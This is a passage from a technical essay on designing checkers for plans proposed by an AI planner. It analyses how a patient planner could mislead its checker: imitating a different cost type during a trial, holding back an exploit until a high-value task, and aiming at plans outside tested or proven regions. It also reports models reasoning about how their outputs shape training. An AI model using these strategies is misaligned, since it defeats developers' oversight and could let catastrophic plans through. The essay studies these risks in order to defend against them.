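The assumption of myopia is reasonable for loan applicants. An applicant who deliberately let the bank reject her would bear the whole loss, and any benefit would go to later applicants. Her case would also be only one of thousands in the bank's data. A single planner, by contrast, supplies all the data and will submit the later plans. Starting a fresh copy for each plan does not make the planner myopic if the copies share the same aims, because a copy that gives up acceptance of its own plan helps the others achieve those aims.

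### Delaying the updates

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that know the designer's learning algorithm and discount future payoffs. An agent values a payoff in the next round at g times the same payoff now, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1. One interpretation is that g is the chance that the agent will still be there next round. A planner whose successor shares its aims loses little by being replaced, so its g could be close to 1 even if developers replace it often.

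Their remedy is to learn slowly. The rule in each round uses only responses that are at least D rounds old. If each round's payoff lies between 0 and 1, misleading the designer today can affect only the payoffs from D rounds onwards, and all of those together are worth at most

g^D + g^(D+1) + … = g^D/(1 − g)

The agent will not give up more than this to influence the rule, so its response comes within that amount of its best payoff for the round. These are the delays that bring the error down to 0.01:

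| Discount factor g | Horizon, 1/(1 − g) | Delay needed, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | About 11,500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | About 138,000 |

No delay is long enough when g is 1. The error is also measured as a fraction of the largest payoff possible in one round. If a single plan might be worth a thousand ordinary ones, an error of 0.01 leaves the planner willing to give up the value of ten ordinary plans to influence its checker.

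Retraining in batches does not provide the delay by itself, because the last plan in a batch affects the next rule. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by running two learners on alternate batches, each learning only from its own batches. At least one full batch then passes before a plan affects any rule, and regret at most doubles.

Regret here has a stricter meaning than loss beyond the best rule in hindsight. It compares the designer's total loss with what the best fixed rule would have lost against an agent who best responds to it. For strategic classification with d features over T rounds, an existing algorithm for myopic agents has regret of order √d·T^(3/4). To create the delay, Haghtalab and colleagues run D copies of it in rotation, so each handles T/D rounds, and the total is of order

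D · √d · (T/D)^(3/4) = D^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4)

The delay D is the horizon H = 1/(1 − g) times a logarithmic factor. The average regret per round is therefore of order √d·(H/T)^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and a further term of order d². It approaches zero as T grows, but halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. With d = 16 features and a horizon of H = 1,000, reducing this expression to 0.1 takes about 2.6 billion plans.

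The bound also depends on conditions that a planner may not meet. The designer has to know g. Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement for pricing and security games, but not for classification. Manipulation costs must be strongly convex, with curvature of at least α > 0, so that each further step costs more than the last. Any response whose payoff is within ε of the best then lies within a distance √(2ε/α) of the best response. With ε = 0.01, this distance is 0.14 when α = 1 and 1.4 when α = 0.01, so the guarantee weakens as manipulation gets easier. The model also assumes that the agent gains steadily as its score rises. A planner that gains only by passing can be almost indifferent between two very different submissions, and a tiny incentive to mislead could then change its response completely.

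### A buyer who does not discount the future

Pricing theory gives a negative result for a fully patient agent. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers the same buyer a good in each of T rounds. The seller announces how the buyer's decisions will affect later prices, but does not know what the good is worth to the buyer. A buyer who refuses high prices early can teach the seller to charge less.

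Amin and colleagues measure regret against a seller who knows the buyer's value and faces an honest buyer. They define the buyer's horizon as the sum of her discount factors over all the rounds, and prove that every pricing algorithm has, for some buyer, regret of at least

horizon/12

If the buyer does not discount, the horizon is T, and the seller loses at least a twelfth of the maximum price per round on average, however long the game lasts. The seller can learn only if the buyer is impatient. If the seller starts at the top price and cuts it slightly after each refusal, average regret approaches zero as the game gets longer, provided the buyer has a fixed value and a short enough horizon.

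The proof converts the repeated game into a single sale. The seller asks the buyer for her value, works out how a buyer with that value would behave over all T rounds, then picks one of those rounds at random and uses its price and decision. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the behaviour chosen for her true value is the best she could do against the algorithm. If an algorithm could learn to charge nearly the full value, this conversion would produce a single sale that also did so, which is impossible.

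For example, suppose the good is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1 to the buyer. In a single sale, the buyer always accepts a price of 0.5 and accepts a price of 1 half the time, so either price earns the seller 0.5 on average. A more complex scheme can't do better, because a buyer who values the good at 1 can act as if it were worth 0.5. The good is worth 0.75 on average, so the seller's average revenue per round is at least 0.25 less than that, whether there is one round or 10,000.

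Ordinary regret would not reveal the problem. If the buyer accepts only prices below 0.01, a price just below 0.01 is the best fixed price in hindsight, which is why Amin and colleagues call the usual guarantee "fairly useless". The same limitation applies to Farina and Perdomo's stability theorem, which evaluates each alternative rule on data that the agent may have produced to mislead.

### Imitating a different type

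A buyer who acts as if the good were worth less to her is imitating another type of buyer. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example with a ranger who protects two conservation areas and can patrol only one at a time. When prices for the wildlife in area 1 are high, a poacher has these payoffs:

| | Poacher goes to area 1 | Poacher goes to area 2 |
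|---|---|---|
| Ranger patrols area 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Ranger patrols area 2 | 3 | −1 |

The ranger's best strategy is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher an average payoff of 0 in either area. At ordinary prices, a successful raid is worth 1 in both areas, and she does best to divide her time equally between them. The ranger does not know the prices and tries to infer them from where the poacher goes. If he acts as he would at ordinary prices, she divides her time equally. His average payoff in area 1 then rises to ½(−1) + ½(3) = 1, and her average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

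The ranger can remove the incentive to pretend. When a poacher behaves as if prices are ordinary, she patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, which makes area 2 the better choice for a poacher who really faces ordinary prices. A pretender would have to go there too, and would get an average payoff of about −1/3. (The paper gives −1, which does not match its payoffs.) The change lowers the ranger's average payoff by only about 0.005 when prices really are ordinary. However, she has to know every type the poacher might be, and Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general.

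The follower can deceive even more when the leader has no list of his possible types. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the leader learns only from how the follower responds to each strategy. By faking those responses, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff, the most she could guarantee whatever he did. To make the outcome he wants look like her best option, he responds to every other strategy in the way that is worst for her. A planner could similarly submit useless plans under every strict checker and good ones under a lenient checker. The analysis compares final outcomes and leaves out what the follower loses while pretending, so it fits best when the learning period is short compared with what follows.

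### From prices to plan checking

The pricing bound carries over only if the planner values later plans as much as the present one and can predict how developers will update the checker. The best checker must also depend on something that only the planner knows, such as its manipulation cost, and developers must have no other way to find it out. These conditions could all hold for a capable planner, but the bound also relies on a direct conflict of interest, in which the buyer loses whatever the seller gains. Developers, by contrast, want correct verdicts and do not mind if the planner benefits from them.

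To see why the conflict matters, suppose that in the scoring example the planner's true cost is 0.5 per point, which calls for a threshold of 5. The developers start with a threshold of 3, which would be right for a cost of 1, and raise it to 5 if they discover that an unsafe draft has passed. The planner can use its low cost on every draft, or it can behave as if its cost were 1 and raise the scores of only those drafts that start above 1.

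| Threshold | Planner's behaviour | Planner's average payoff per draft | Unsafe drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Raises every draft | 1 | All |
| 3 | Acts as if its cost were 1 | 0.625 | None |
| 5 | Responds to its true cost | 0.125 | None |

If the developers keep updating, a patient planner will go on pretending, and every verdict will be correct. Getting one unsafe draft accepted gains the planner at most 1, but it then loses 0.5 on each later draft, so it behaves well whenever g is above two thirds. The threat of an update works like the audits that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti propose, and has a similar weakness. If getting one unsafe draft accepted were worth 100 to the planner instead of 2, the threat would deter it only if g were above about 0.995.

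Pretending does harm if the developers run a trial and then freeze the checker. Suppose they keep the threshold at 3 for a trial of 1,000 drafts, then freeze it at a value based on the results. By acting as if its cost were 1, the planner loses 0.375 per draft during the trial and gains 0.875 per draft afterwards. The planner gains overall if the frozen checker is used on more than about 430 drafts, and half the drafts the frozen checker accepts will be unsafe.

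### Whether current models reason about updates

A planner can influence how its checker is updated only if it considers how its behaviour will affect later rules. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports related reasoning in transcripts of standard evaluations at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training. Their best guess is that it grew out of habits of thinking about tests and rewards that the model acquired during reinforcement learning.

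OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered this effect but went ahead anyway.

These observations are only weak evidence that a planner would steer its checker. They concern updates to the model itself, and in the GLM-5.3 examples the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. To mislead its checker, a planner would also have to give up something now for a later advantage, which takes more than thinking about updates. But the observations make it risky to assume that a planner is myopic just because nobody has told it about future versions of its checker.

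### Keeping the checker fixed or updating it

A planner can use the same exploit indefinitely against a checker that never changes. Updating the checker lets developers repair its errors, but it also gives the planner a reason to choose which errors they see.

Suppose a planner with a g of 0.9 has found an exploit worth 1 to it on an ordinary task and 100 on a major task. One task in a hundred is major. Developers notice every use of the exploit and can patch it.

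| Developers' policy | Planner's best course | Chance of an exploit on a major task |
|---|---|---|
| Never patch | Use the exploit on every task | Nearly 100% over a long run |
| Patch after the first use | Wait for a major task | Nearly 100% over a long run |
| Patch 66 rounds after the first use | Use it on every task until the patch | 48% |

If the developers patch the flaw immediately, waiting for a major task is worth about 8.3 to the planner, compared with 1 for using the exploit on an ordinary task. A myopic planner would use it on the first task, which has only a 1 per cent chance of being major. Delaying the patch makes the patient planner reveal the exploit as early as the myopic one, but the developers then have to leave a known flaw open for 66 rounds. At a g of 0.999, they would have to leave it open for about 11,500 rounds, and a major task would almost certainly arrive in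 that time.

Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by updating the checker on evidence that the planner does not control. A laboratory can correct its world model using the results of its own contained experiments, or hire people to look for flaws. The planner then gains nothing by altering its submissions, unless it helps to design or interpret the experiments.

Developers can also allow only updates that make the checker stricter. If each new version accepts only plans that the previous one accepted, the planner can't get a plan through that the original checker would have rejected, whatever it submits. This would prevent the periodic loosening that Jagadeesan and colleagues found in repeated retraining. But the planner can still save an exploit for a major task, and false rejections will accumulate because developers can never reverse them.

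## Counting errors when one error can be catastrophic

The loss used in strategic classification treats false rejections and false acceptances as equally bad, so an ever-stricter checker's false rejections would count heavily against it. Equal weighting may suit a school choosing pupils, but it does not suit a laboratory where a false rejection wastes a week's work and a false acceptance could release a pathogen.

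### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose that 90 per cent of a planner's drafts are safe, and that the planner can make any change to a draft without effort, but no change affects whether the draft is safe. The most accurate checker then accepts every draft and is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a checker that rejects every draft.

Suppose each accepted safe plan has a value of 1, each false acceptance has a value of −w, and each rejection has a value of 0. Accepting everything is then worth 0.9 − 0.1w per draft. When w exceeds 9, this is negative, and the rule with 10 per cent accuracy is better.

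A more selective checker can have the same problem. If it wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of all plans and judges the rest correctly, its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. But if w is a million, the expected loss from false acceptances, per plan checked, is 1,000 times the benefit of one safe plan, while the expected gain from safe plans is less than one such benefit.

For a single plan with a probability p of being unsafe, acceptance is worthwhile only if (1 − p) − pw is positive, or

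p < 1/(1 + w)

When the two errors count equally, this allows any plan that is more likely safe than not. When w is a million, it allows only plans whose risk of being unsafe is below about one in a million. The checker then has to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, which even a checker that is very accurate on average may be unable to do.

Some would object to assigning a numerical loss to catastrophe at all. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, holds that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. On that view, developers should limit the probability of catastrophe before they weigh any benefits, and they need a way to show they have met the limit.

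### How many clean tests a rare failure needs

If a checker fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, developers need enough clean tests to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
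| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and advises them not to treat an operation as safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for a limit of one in a million from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

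Smaller test sets can still be informative about common failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. With 520 test prompts, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07 if that rate is 1 per cent and by 0.77 if it is 0.1 per cent. If the higher rate is one in 10,000, the multiplier is 0.97, so a clean result provides hardly any evidence.

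In Kaur's calculations, skilled attackers provide more evidence than large samples. Suppose a team would succeed 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attempt by this team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. This supports hiring people to look for exploits in a plan checker. But developers would have to know how often these people would find an exploit that a capable planner could find. If they always miss it, their failure is no evidence that it doesn't exist. The planner could be used as the attacker instead, but if it recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them, running more adds little information.

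Developers usually find failures during testing, fix them and carry on. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop testing. On records of real coding-agent sessions, certifying that this chance was below 10 per cent took an average of 3,045 sessions.

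All these bounds cover only the distribution that the tests came from. Li and colleagues can adjust for a different one, but only if developers know how much more likely each task is in use than in testing, and if that ratio has an upper limit. They consider the problem hopeless if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one run to the next, because past runs would then carry no information about future ones. A planner that searches for plans the checker will pass can change the distribution drastically. Even after 3 million clean tests, a search through millions of candidates may find a flaw that affects fewer than one random plan in a million.

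Two ways of reducing the number of tests do not solve this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the worst risk among many unseen queries from a smaller sample. The unseen queries must come from the same distribution as the sample. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines testing with proof. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, developers can certify an overall failure rate below one in a billion by showing that the rate among the remaining inputs is below one in a million. That takes 3 million tests instead of 3 billion. But the thousandth is a share of the test distribution, and a planner could draw all its plans from the part the proof doesn't cover.

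### Designing for costs below the true ones

Strategic classification can offer something that does not depend on the distribution of drafts. Take a fixed checker and assume that manipulation is cosmetic, so that each draft keeps its label. If acceptance is worth G, the drafts that get through under a cost function c are

A(c) = {x : c(x, y) < G for some accepted y}

Suppose developers assume a cost function c′ that is never higher than the true one. Any change that is worth making at the true costs is also worth making at the assumed costs. Every draft in A(c) is therefore also in A(c′), and

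Pr[x is unsafe and in A(c)] ≤ Pr[x is unsafe and in A(c′)]

If the assumed costs are no higher than the true ones, a checker whose false acceptance rate is at most b under the assumed costs also has a rate of at most b under the true ones. The bound also holds if the designer overestimates G. Costs do not have to be separable. If no unsafe draft can get through at the assumed costs, none can at the true costs, whichever drafts the planner starts with. When only false acceptances count, the worst cost function in a set is the lowest, so the minimax remedy is to design the checker for that one.

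This seems to contradict the finding by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld that deliberately low guesses can fail, but the errors in that case are all false rejections. In the scoring example, a guess of 0.5 per point, and so a threshold of 5, has these results:

| True cost per point | Unsafe drafts accepted | Safe drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | All | None |
| 0.45 | 44% | None |
| 0.5 | None | None |
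| 0.6 | None | 67% |
| 0.67 or more | None | All |

A guess only a quarter below the true cost loses every safe plan. Whether a low guess is worth that loss depends on w. Suppose developers are 99 per cent sure that the cost is 1 and give a 1 per cent chance to 0.5. A threshold of 3 then has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.005w per draft, and a threshold of 5 has an expected value of 0.005. The higher threshold is better if w is above 99, meaning that a false acceptance does more harm than 99 safe plans do good, even though this threshold will almost certainly reject everything.

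A low guess about how hard manipulation is protects developers only if they also design the checker to limit false acceptances. If they assume manipulation takes no effort and then maximise accuracy, they will accept every draft whenever most drafts are safe.

The argument also needs care when manipulation changes what a plan does. Lower costs still give the planner more options, but it may use them to choose a safe plan. Suppose acceptance is worth 2, and a rejected draft has two accepted substitutes. The unsafe one costs 1 and the safe one costs 1.5, but the developers estimate that the safe one costs only 0.5. They haven't overestimated any cost, yet they predict that the planner will submit the safe plan when it will actually submit the unsafe one. To protect against this, developers have to count every unsafe accepted plan within the planner's reach at the assumed costs, including those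 they don't expect it to choose.

### The price in safe plans

Strict rules impose costs on those who deserve to pass. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to get accepted:

E[min over accepted y of c(x, y), given that x is qualified]

In this model, moving to features that indicate a higher chance of being qualified takes effort, and moving further up takes more. Moving to features that indicate a lower chance takes none. Every rule is then equivalent to a threshold on that chance. As the threshold rises, the burden never falls, while accuracy rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is at or above 0.5, the best threshold when nobody games the rule. Any rule that is more accurate than a threshold of 0.5 also imposes a higher burden.

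Milli and colleagues set aside thresholds above the most accurate one, because these have a higher burden and lower accuracy. But developers who fear false acceptances have a reason to consider them, since raising the threshold can only reduce the number of unsafe plans that pass. The starting threshold of 0.5 also depends on treating false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad. If a false acceptance counts w times as much as a false rejection, the best threshold without gaming is w/(1 + w), or about 0.999999 when w is a million.

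In the scoring example, the average safe draft starts at 1.5, so a threshold of 3 with a cost of 1 per point has a social burden of 1.5. At a threshold of 5 the burden is 3.5, which is more than acceptance is worth, so the planner gives up on all its safe drafts. Milli and colleagues show that the burden can be heavier for disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution makes its rule more accurate. Safe but unusual plans, such as a new route for synthesising a drug, might be in a similar position to a disadvantaged group, because they have to overcome more doubt than routine plans.

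The extreme case is to reject every plan, which guarantees no false acceptances at any manipulation cost and against any planner. Its value of 0 is better than an expected loss of 1,000 per plan, but the value is 0 only if doing nothing is harmless. If the planner is proposing ways to contain an epidemic, a false rejection could be the catastrophe, and a loss that counts only false acceptances would mislead developers.

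### Surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learning when any action might be the dangerous one. In each of T rounds, a learner sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise

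μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of surviving all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's.

In most learning theory, sublinear regret is enough, which means that the average loss per round approaches zero. Suppose a learner makes √T mistakes in T rounds, and each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its regret is sublinear because its mistakes become rarer, but its chance of survival is 37 per cent over 10,000 rounds and 0.004 per cent over a million. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, where total regret approaches zero.

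They prove that this is impossible in general. For any learner that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, there are problems on which the mentor always survives but the learner's chance of survival approaches zero. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. With 100 million rounds, a million sections and 100,000 questions, for example, the learner never asks about at least 90 per cent of the sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of the rounds that fall in them. Each wrong guess has at most a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe, but the learner makes about 45 million of them, so its overall chance of survival is about 0.001 per cent.

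Their positive result uses an algorithm with two parts. In the first, the learner asks the mentor questions at random times and gives more weight to policies that agree with her answers, which keeps mistakes rare. In the second, the learner asks whenever it intends to take an action that she has not given as the answer for any sufficiently similar input, which keeps each mistake small. Under certain conditions, regret and the share of rounds with questions both approach zero. In plan checking, the checker would be the learner, the submitted plans the inputs, and a human expert the mentor.

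The mentor has to be reliable, because regret measures only how much worse the checker does than the mentor. If a planner finds a plan that fools the mentor too, the checker can have no regret and still cause a catastrophe. A mentor who wrongly accepts one catastrophic plan in a million has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million plans without accepting a catastrophic one.

What the mentor does for one input must also be nearly as safe for similar inputs. Using her action for x′ on the input x may change the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this condition local generalisation. It has to hold for some measure of distance, and the regret bound grows in proportion to L. A planner cannot change whether the condition holds, but it can look for cases where L is large, such as a script that differs from an approved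 one by a single character and deletes everything. If any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the learner must never make a mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this standard is unattainable.

The learner must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One version of this condition requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly its policies can label a set of inputs. It also requires smooth inputs, meaning that each input comes from a distribution that makes no region more than 1/σ times as likely as uniform sampling would. A planner that submits the same exploit every time violates smoothness for every value of σ.

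The other version allows arbitrary inputs, so it still holds when the planner chooses them. It requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs one at a time can force on the best possible learner. Even a simple threshold on a continuous score has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always pick a score between those known to be safe and those known to be unsafe. Restricting the rule to 1,000 possible thresholds reduces the dimension to at most 9. Plaut and colleagues show that learning from arbitrary inputs is possible for some classes with a finite VC dimension, but they leave open whether it is possible for all of them.

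Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee improves slowly. With n features and T plans, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions to the expert grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For ten features and a million plans, that is about 720,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on questions also grows with the spread of the inputs, so a planner that keeps submitting unfamiliar plans can keep the expert busy even if it gets no dangerous plan accepted.

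If rejection is always safe, a checker can avoid catastrophe without a mentor by rejecting everything, so the harder problem is to be useful as well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a learner that also wants reward. It proves that the learner's average reward can approach the mentor's while its questions become rare, even though some errors are permanent and the environment is never reset. The proof assumes that a fixed transition function determines each new state, so it covers a planner that adapts to the checker only if the state includes everything the planner remembers.

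In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers a learner that has no mentor and can only follow a baseline policy or abstain. If inputs come from a fixed distribution, the learner can avoid irreparable errors and still achieve sublinear regret by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. If every input is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible. A planner could put a checker in this second situation by submitting only unfamiliar plans, and the checker's only safe response would be to reject them all.

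### When selecting for a high score stops helping

A planner usually submits the plans that the world model rates most highly. Whether these are also the safest depends on how often the model makes extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this with the equation

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal (here, how safe a plan really is), M is the proxy that someone selects for, and ξ is the error. They assume at first that ξ is independent of G, and ask what happens to G as selection for M becomes stricter.

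The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Compare a good plan with a G of 1 and a bad plan with a G of 0. The table gives the number of times likelier the good plan is to score above a threshold, for three kinds of error:

| Score threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
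| 11 | 40,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the chance that the power-law error exceeds x falls as x^(−2.5).)

With normally distributed errors, a higher score remains better evidence of a good plan, so stricter selection keeps helping. With exponential errors and a goal that cannot exceed 1, higher scores eventually stop being better evidence, and G levels off below its maximum. With power-law errors, moderate selection helps, but a very high score mostly indicates a very large error, so very strict selection brings G back towards the average for plans chosen at random. If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, though, the proxy remains an excellent guide however strict the selection is.

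Even when M and G are highly correlated overall, selecting only the candidates that score highest on M can be counterproductive. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that this can happen when the share selected is below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. That threshold is about half of the candidates when ρ is 0.9, 14 per cent when it is 0.99, and 1 per cent when it is 0.99995. If a planner submits the best of a million candidates, the correlation would have to be within a trillionth of 1 to avoid this risk.

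They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much users' tastes will shift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting that scored highest on that measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

Harm can be much worse than this if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but a thicker tail where G is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of G falls without limit. Developers who measured only the average and variance of the error would find nothing wrong. Something similar could happen in plan checking, because a score has a maximum but the harm a plan can do may not. When a plan with a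 high score turns out to be catastrophic, the error is about as large as the catastrophe, so the tail of the errors resembles the tail of the harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their version of this argument speculative, because their main theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then among plans that score above a high threshold m, the average of G is about

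m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They require the goal to vary more than the error, so a is greater than b. The average then keeps rising with m, even though the correlation between M and G among the selected plans approaches zero. They call this case benign. Without the requirement, stricter selection can make plans worse even when no tail is thick. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, which falls as m rises.

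In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. Selecting for M then drives G to its minimum. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², plans that score above 10 have an average G of about 0.01. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that G falls faster when the tail is thinner, because a large error is then an even stronger sign of a small G.

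Developers therefore need to know how large the errors can get and which plans they affect, but the errors that matter most are too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Developers who lack this knowledge can still limit how far into the tail the planner searches, for instance by penalising divergence from a base distribution (see "Guarantees that limit how strongly the planner selects").

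## Guarantees that cover every plan

However strictly a planner selects, a guarantee that holds for each plan separately covers whichever plan it picks. Logicians and computer scientists call a checker sound if it meets a condition of this kind:

For every plan x, if the checker accepts x, then x meets the safety specification in the world model.

### A proof that does not mention the planner

Suppose the checker accepts a plan only if it comes with a formal proof that the plan meets the specification in the world model. Soundness then follows in four steps:

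1. Let x be any plan that the checker accepts.
2. The checker has verified every line of a proof that x meets the specification in the world model, because it accepts nothing without one.
3. The permitted rules of proof lead from true statements only to other true statements.
4. Therefore x meets the specification in the world model.

The argument assumes nothing about the planner, because any such assumption would have to enter at step 1, and that step applies equally to a random plan, an honest draft and the best of a billion attempts. The argument doesn't use manipulation costs, because it never compares x with a draft. It also takes no average, so it requires no population, and the planner's goal and patience are irrelevant because it doesn't predict what the planner will submit. Hardt and colleagues needed the costs to work out which households would pass, and the distribution D to turn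 wrong verdicts into an error rate. A checker that computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation is sound in the same way if its bound is never below the probability in the world model.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example of how a single counterexample refutes a claim about every case. A program returns its input unchanged, and the claim is that every input within 0.1 of 1 produces an output of at least 1. About half of those inputs do, but 0.99 does not, so the claim is false.

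Soundness does not require the checker to accept any safe plans, so a checker that rejects everything is sound. The share of safe plans it accepts is a separate property, and an average-case guarantee is enough for that. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, describes a model trained to prove its answers to a fixed verification algorithm. The model succeeds with high probability on a random input, while the algorithm's soundness holds for every input and against any model. If a planner similarly fails to find a proof for 5 per cent of its safe plans, the developers cannot use those plans but are no less safe.

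The proof assumes that the checker makes no mistakes at step 2. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that a language model acting as verifier can miss flawed arguments when a subject is near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, its accuracy was close to chance. Formal proofs are much easier to check than to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. The planner can then write the proof without having to be trusted, though it could still search for a bug in that code.

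### How accurate the world model has to be

The proof is about the world model, so it may not hold when the plan runs in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about software can be correct and still not cover such an attack.

Let R(x) be the true probability that plan x causes a catastrophe, let R̂(x) be the model's estimate, and let L be the highest risk that the developers will tolerate. Suppose the model never underestimates the risk of any plan by more than d. If the checker accepts only plans with an estimate of at most L − d, then every accepted plan satisfies

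R(x) ≤ R̂(x) + d ≤ L

For example, if the limit L is 1 per cent and d is 0.4 percentage points, the checker should accept only estimates of at most 0.6 per cent. If the model can also overestimate by 0.4 points, a plan is certain to pass only if its true risk is at most 0.2 per cent, so some acceptable plans will fail. When d is larger than L, the checker has to reject everything. A limit of one in a million is therefore usable only if the model never underestimates a plan's risk by more than that.

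Now suppose the error is one in a million only on average. The model might estimate zero risk for every plan when one plan in a million is certain to cause a catastrophe and the rest have no risk. A safety margin of 0.4 percentage points is 4,000 times the average error, yet every catastrophic plan still passes. A planner that picks a plan because the model underestimates its risk will pick one of these.

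More generally, if the average error over a distribution of plans is a, the error on a plan that makes up a share p of that distribution can be as large as a/p. In the example, a plan with a share of one in a million could have an error of 1, the largest possible error in a probability.

The same distinction matters for plans with many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model will be safe in the world with probability at least

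(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.001, that is 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. But ε has to hold for the steps the planner actually takes. If it only means the model is wrong about one situation in a thousand, a planner can choose a plan whose 100 steps all fall in situations the model gets wrong.

Tests can bound the model's error on every plan only if developers also know how much the error can change between tested plans. Suppose n numbers between 0 and 1 describe a plan completely, and changing each of them by at most s changes the error by at most s. Developers could divide each number's range into 100 equal parts and measure the error at the centre of every cell. Any plan then differs from some tested plan by at most 0.005 in each number, so its error is at most 0.5 percentage points above the largest measured error. This takes a million tests when n is 3 and 10²⁰ when n is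 10.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count the top three levels as strong. Levels 9 and 10 require a sound bound, but level 8 includes methods that have covered only a known share of the possible cases. That is too weak against a planner that can submit a plan from the uncovered cases.

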